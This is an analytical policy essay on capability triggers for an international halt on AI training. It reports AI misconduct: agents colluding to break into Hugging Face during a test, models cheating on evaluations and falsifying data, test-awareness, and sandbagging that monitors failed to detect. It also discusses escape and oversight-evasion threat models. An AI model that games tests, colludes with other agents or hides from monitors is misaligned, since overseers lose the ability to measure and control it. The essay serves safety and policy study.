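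A treaty could not simply adopt one company's threshold by name, because the companies keep changing their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early December. Nicolas Miailhe's opinion piece in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have thresholds of some kind, but that there is no common benchmark.

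### Self-replication and evasion of oversight

A model that could copy itself to other computers and pay for its own upkeep might continue operating after its developer tried to shut it down. OpenAI defines this kind of self-replication as the ability to keep running, make copies, resist being switched off, obtain the resources to grow, and commit illegal acts, in ways that together cause severe harm. The definition excludes models that rely on abilities OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by expert hacking would count under cybersecurity. OpenAI treats self-replication as a research topic and has not set a threshold that would stop development, because it considers its account of the danger immature.

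Testers can check many of the steps separately in a sealed network, including obtaining money, renting a server, copying the weights and starting the copy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to break out of its training environment, which gives some evidence about escape. No one can safely test whether an escaped model would survive people's attempts to stop it, which would depend partly on how good those attempts were.

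A model that could evade oversight would weaken all the other triggers, because it could deceive its testers and hide its other abilities. It might also sabotage the training of its successors. Google sets a threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google commits to periodic risk assessments once a model crosses this threshold.

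Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The same model could therefore be above the threshold at a company that lets it write training code and below it at a company that uses it to answer customers' emails. This makes sense for managing risk, but it would be awkward in a treaty, because a change in how a company uses a model could trigger a halt.

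Evasion is also the hardest of the six to measure, since a model that is good at it may appear to be bad at it. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Google's wording addresses this problem by requiring evidence that the danger is absent. A treaty with the same requirement would make a halt easy to trigger and very hard to end.

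### Mass persuasion

Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for AI that dramatically increases what professional persuaders achieve per dollar, for example in votes changed. If developers forbid political use, the benefit could go to people willing to break the rules or steal the model, and if they allow it, money could buy political power more easily. Karnofsky also sees strong persuasion as a warning that a model might later persuade a company's employees to bypass its safeguards.

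Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold for persuasion used to describe content "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief, but the company dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that much of the remedy lies with society, but argues that this does not excuse the developer.

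Researchers can measure persuasion with ordinary experiments. They expose one group of volunteers to an AI campaign and another to conventional advertising, then compare the cost of each change of mind. But no particular cost marks the point where persuasion becomes catastrophic. Google also expects harm from persuasion to develop more slowly than harm in its other risk categories and thinks society could defend itself, which gives governments less reason to stop training in advance.

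### The red lines from Beijing and the Global Call

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of AI red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those treaties treat some risks as intolerable, so that governments prohibit them instead of managing them. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 applied the same reasoning to AI. Their consensus statement says that no AI system should:

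- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

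The list covers every candidate except mass persuasion. Its wording is simple enough for politicians to endorse, but it contains no numbers. The signatories did not say how large a loss is "serious" or how much help with a weapon is "substantial". Testers would need to know both before they could report that a model had crossed a line.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent figures, including Bengio and Russell, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, but their examples included both limits on how people use AI, such as keeping it out of nuclear command, and limits on what systems can do. Bans on uses can be valuable, but they don't work as capability triggers, because a violation doesn't show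 that a model has become more capable.

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. With less than a month left, no such agreement appears to be in force or close to being signed. The White House accord is voluntary, the US–China dialogue has produced no published red lines, and Britain hopes for signatures on its compact only in November 2027.

Miailhe argued in The Korea Times in September that definitions could come first and binding rules later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists announced the ozone hole seven weeks later, and governments agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But the hole was evidence of damage that had already occurred, and governments adopting a capability trigger would have to commit themselves before they had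 such evidence.

### Triggers based on behaviour, incidents or speed

Most of these proposals concern what a model can do. An agreement could also stop training because of how a model behaves, because of a real incident, or because AI is improving too quickly.

A capability trigger can detect a model that is perfectly obedient and has harmed nobody, but would be dangerous if a terrorist used it. It misses abilities nobody thought to test.

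A behaviour trigger would respond to a model that disobeys, deceives or tries to escape. The Beijing line on seeking power is one example. OpenAI applies a similar principle to its own products. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, and it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A behaviour trigger could catch a model that repeatedly ignored its limits, even if its skills were below every threshold. It would miss an obedient model that helped an attacker, and a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

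Incidents can expose failures that testers did not anticipate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, cited the break-in and a forthcoming model's possible cyber abilities as separate reasons for concern. OpenAI later concluded from the break-in that it could not rely on sealed test environments alone. A halt triggered by an incident would rest on evidence that is hard to deny, since the victim can confirm it. But the harm has to happen first, which is unacceptable if it is a pandemic. An incident may also reflect one company's poor security and reveal little about its rivals' models.

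A trigger based on the speed of AI progress would respond to a general surge in ability, including abilities that nobody had recognised as dangerous. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants legislation both to limit recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of development. A speed trigger would miss a model that became able to design a pathogen while progress was slow. It can also cause false alarms when companies buy more chips, which is why Anthropic's test of acceleration requires automation to be a plausible cause.

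An agreement can combine these approaches. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement does this, with the capable research agent as an early indicator and the acceleration as a late one. Each additional condition reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability but raises the chance of stopping training by mistake.

### Capabilities that are already present or useful for defence

OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that its Astra model meets the company's Critical cyber threshold. A treaty signed now with that threshold as its trigger would halt training on the day it took effect. This immediate moratorium would give no warning, and it would lose the support of people willing to sign only because they thought the capability was far off. Negotiators who wanted a conditional agreement would have to choose a cyber capability beyond those of existing models. The same problem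 may apply to a trigger based on giving novices help with known biological weapons, since Anthropic already maintains the safeguards it assigns to that threshold.

A halt can also stop work that protects people. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical, to a small group of vetted security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings and proposed repairs to the maintainers of Linux.

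During a halt on training, defenders could keep using the models they already have, but they would be worse off later if companies outside the agreement, or criminals with stolen models, kept improving while the defenders' tools stayed the same. Restricting who can use a hacking model deals with misuse more directly and leaves defenders free to work. Biological weapons are different because software companies can release a fix in days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. Even there, strictly controlling access to a model may protect people better than halting training of the next one.

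Automated AI research is a stronger candidate for a general halt because the danger comes from development itself, and restricting customers' access would not remove it. OpenAI has also accepted a limit in principle, writing that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Negotiators may not have long to agree on a threshold before AI systems reach it. An AI-written news summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing"), cites a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It is unclear which threshold, if any, prompted the decision.

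## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

Company thresholds are the closest thing so far to a test of capability triggers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models reach levels they had described in advance. The two companies also paused or delayed frontier training at least four times in the second half of 2026. Only one of the four stops below began with a finding about a model's capabilities, and that stop was partial.

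| When | Company | Stated reason | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Its agents had broken into another company's systems | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | It could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber threshold | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Until each piece of work met them |
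| September | OpenAI | Safety and security work, after several incidents | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended, until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| November–January | Anthropic | Higher safety and security standards | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems while taking a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. The testing organisation METR investigated independently and reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR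 believed they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. Under the new rules, an automated monitor alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

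No capability threshold required any of this. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and it says that Astra, the first to reach that level, was not involved in the attack. A treaty triggered only by the Critical cyber threshold would have let training continue in July.

### How OpenAI declared Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

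Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. OpenAI's framework did not require a halt at that level, so training continued.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. After a few days of testing and advice from experts, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue under monitoring. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into secure environments first.

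The formal finding followed on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also saw Astra break out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

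OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face case, Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and other safeguards would still have to stop the roughly one in twelve attempts that Astra did not refuse. AFP reported that the release began on 3 September.

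OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it declared the threshold met, which weakens the hope that a confirmed threshold will stop training. The stops had followed the break-in and the "cannot rule out" warning, and by the time the company was sure about the capability, it had decided that its safeguards were adequate. Stopping early was in one respect to its credit, because acting on suspicion is safer than waiting for proof. The restart was also consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

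OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began the rewrite in August, when models were already approaching or reaching that threshold. OpenAI therefore published what safeguards at this level must achieve on the same day that it judged Astra's sufficient. This was possible because of a weakness that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the earlier revision, had already identified. The sections on safeguards set no level of assurance that the company had to reach, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

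OpenAI has since set itself stricter requirements during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats a full safety case as an aspiration. By November, a model had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself, and its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the results.

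The September pause was broader than the two in the summer. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

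### Permission to follow a rival down

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's provision for adjusting its requirements has four conditions, which appear in both its short public summary and the full text. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict controls on OpenAI's model prevent less harm once an equally dangerous model is freely available elsewhere. This is sometimes true. For example, if anyone can already obtain a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second one adds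 less danger than the first did.

The argument works better for releasing a model than for training the next one, because a rival's careless release does not make it safer for OpenAI to develop a more capable system. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because safeguards can be "more protective" than a very lax competitor's and still be lax. If several companies adopted the clause, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August or September announcements about Astra. But an international halt with a similar exception would last only as long as the least cooperative developer allowed, even if that developer was outside the agreement.

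### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause of any company and later withdrew it. Its 2023 policy set AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the policy's text, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to comply with the safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering development and deployment.

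Anthropic made the first real decision in May 2025, when it activated its third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so it didn't need to pause. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main weapons danger was large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference. The explanation is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can revise a requirement just as it begins to apply.

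Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. This mostly failed because Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this was not strong evidence that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it was finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the safeguards anyway. A company can do that on a suspicion, but it is much harder to persuade a competitor to give up months of work on the same suspicion.

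Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the general promise to pause. The company gave three main reasons: the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

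Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, in which case it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably where a pause would be both most needed and most expensive. Anthropic objects to stopping alone, as it did in its June essay.

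According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely considered this a broken commitment. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth much. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. By September the company held that its models had reached the lower weapons threshold, which concerns known weapons and people with basic training, but not the higher one. Neither finding stopped any training. Under the February policy, even reaching the higher threshold would have led Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and draft policy recommendations, rather than halt training.

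### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January because it wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. According to Mathur, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

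IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes Amodei as promising to extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another while testing it.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The blog also points out that Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, five weeks before the same delay appeared in an essay as evidence of responsibility.

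The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, as the blog's author accepts. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Outsiders still can't establish how much it changed. Pretraining dates slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a bad batch of data, and only someone with access to the company's plans, such as an inspector who had seen the original schedule, could tell a safety delay from a convenient one.

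Thezvi instead criticizes Amodei for promising that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely without explaining how he would know. A capability trigger is supposed to define that point in advance. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, and the company has published no test for ending it, so the delay provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would obey a trigger.

### Have the old alarm bells already rung?

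Some critics argue for "retroactive" if-then commitments, meaning those a careful person would have written in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. Such a person would probably have said that developers should pause if an AI system appears to deceive people or pretends to share its makers' aims. Models have since done this, or come close to it, and no general halt followed. The critics conclude that companies should act as though they had made this commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it only nearly met the conditions.

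The argument is strong as a warning that people get used to new abilities. Each one arrives in a model people already use, apparently without disaster, so it soon seems normal. By the time a model nears a threshold, the people deciding whether to honour it also have far more money at stake than when they wrote it.

But the retroactive promises are hypothetical, and it is easy to choose, in hindsight, conditions that models have since met. People in 2020 also knew less about which abilities were dangerous. Even in 2023, Anthropic's policy treated an early ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for more testing, because it had come to believe that the ability at that level did not justify the stricter safeguards. If it was right, a halt at the old threshold would have sacrificed a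 lot for little gain in safety.

Moving a threshold therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but the reason given for moving it matters. Anthropic's 2024 change rested on a claim about danger, which outside experts could examine and dispute. The removal of the pause in 2026 rested largely on competition and politics, neither of which makes a capability less dangerous. An agreement could allow changes based on new evidence about danger, but require the parties to publish that evidence and have someone else review it, preferably well before any model nears the threshold. Without these requirements, companies will tend to judge a threshold too cautious when it is about to cost them money.

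### Companies as their own judges

Both companies gave up weeks of frontier work although no law or treaty compelled them to, and OpenAI did so more than once. But in each case the company that stood to lose from a halt also wrote the condition for halting, weighed the evidence and decided when it had done enough. Even if every decision was correct, a competitor in Beijing or San Francisco had no good way to know that. Anthropic concedes this in its own policy, where it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate.

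METR made a first attempt at an outside assessment, working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, it estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling, but it concerns overall capabilities, so the estimate cannot settle whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the published report have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

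Agreements between states could hold up better or worse than the companies' promises. A shared halt that each side could check would remove much of the fear of stopping alone, which is the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI give for hedging their promises. But employees, customers, journalists and, in Anthropic's case, shareholders scrutinise the two companies. A government training a model in a secret military facility would face far less scrutiny and might think it had far more to gain by cheating. The companies' pauses of a few weeks are also a poor guide to whether anyone would honour a year-long halt.

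## Can tests show whether a model has a dangerous capability?

Even an impartial declaring body would have to rely on test results, which can be wrong in either direction. Completing a dangerous task without cheating is good evidence that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. In 2026, one leading model cheated too often for testers to score it, and another, when its developer told it to do badly on purpose, could do so without getting caught.

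### What a low score leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release, describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better elicitation, longer runs or further training might reveal more capabilities. Someone who stole the model could spend months trying these methods, while outside testers often get a few days.

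The effect of refusals is fairly easy to measure. OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous questions, and a declined question normally counts as a wrong answer. The company therefore calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit for that test. Astra's results on four biology tests were:

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Mark based on experts' results |
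|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on laboratory know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra passes the know-how test depends on how refusals are scored. The gap between its two scores equals 16 of the 60 questions. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, above the pass mark.

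Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one for three harder tests of biological prediction. It did slightly better than the ordinary Astra on two of them and slightly worse on the third, and neither reached the mark on any. Extra elicitation doesn't always reveal hidden ability, but testers can't know whether it will until they try it.

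More time and better tools made a large difference in hacking tests. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a well-protected browser, gave it the source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the test after a day. They then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

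Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 other hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results are compatible because the targets and working conditions were different. However, a declaring body that had seen only Irregular's report would have had less reason to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold.

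Scholefield and colleagues note that different prompts can significantly change a model's score on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a similar effect on behaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

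Faulty grading can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one hacking benchmark could not reliably identify the cause of a software flaw, which limited the score any model could reach.

### When a high score misleads

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model used the capability being tested to get it. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the score reflected answers seen in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. In a protein test, partly trained versions of Astra inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI is retiring that test.

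Cheating caused the most serious problem of this kind in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually less often on longer ones.

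METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Using its standard test software, it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
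|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest equals nearly seven working weeks.

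If a treaty had set its trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, Sol would have been well below it under METR's usual rule and well above it under the other two. The scoring rule would have determined whether every company in the agreement had to stop training.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it has not shown, although cheating may require considerable skill at hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

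Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The company found 11 questions that the model had answered in unintended ways, removed the leaked answers and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 of them right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning tasks with the loophole closed is probably the best remedy, but it takes time, and testers have to find the loophole first.

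METR instead relied on further test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own data and on the assumption that progress had stayed close to its trend. That assumption would be wrong if ability had jumped suddenly, which is when a halt might be most urgent.

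Even when cheating is not a problem, time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, compared with eight times for Sol under the usual rule.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a problem because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

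To estimate how Astra would behave in real work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming assistant. It had Astra and Sol each continue every task from the same point, with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour, so awareness that the models put into words did not account for Astra's better result.

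Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of awareness in scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. At one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

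These studies show how often a model mentions a test, but they can't show whether that awareness changed its behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Astra's simulated attacks on software suppliers. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. The institute could not tell whether this was true, and was running further experiments.

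Anthropic took a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the patterns inside the model that correspond to recognising a test. Thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would mean that it is somewhat less safe in real use than its test results suggest. Anthropic also suggests that suspicion may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, and could protect it in real use too. Thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

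Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, so it is most relevant to a behaviour trigger. The danger for a capability trigger is that a model will recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI tested whether it could catch a model sandbagging by telling Astra and Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Other AI systems then looked for signs that the models had given wrong answers on purpose.

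A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. It caught fewer than 11% of Astra's, and the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's on 50 programming tasks. OpenAI also tried the first stage of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning. This stage caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions and 2.1% of Astra's on the programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

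A drop of 16 percentage points could easily take a model's score below a trigger's pass mark. But these experiments show only that Astra can sandbag, not that it tends to, because OpenAI told it to underperform in each one. On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI saw no attempt to hide the sandbagging when it mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to avoid it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade them, and that Astra generally violates restrictions less often than Sol. However, a developer that wanted to avoid a halt could also tell its model to underperform.

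Better behaviour is also hard to interpret. In June METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal evidence, it would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR added that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved less than Sol in most tests and was better at hiding when told to. Astra may be better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but its good results alone can't show whether it is.

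### From a test score to real harm

A model can genuinely pass a test and still be of little use to an attacker. On the troubleshooting test in the table above, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%, less than half of Astra's score. Such results suggest that a model could coach a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether models could do this in practice.

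The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The only instructions the staff gave them were safety training and a statement of each task's goal. The people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

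The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with access to AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of those without access (6.6%). That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people using AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which runs from a slight hindrance to more than double the chance of success.

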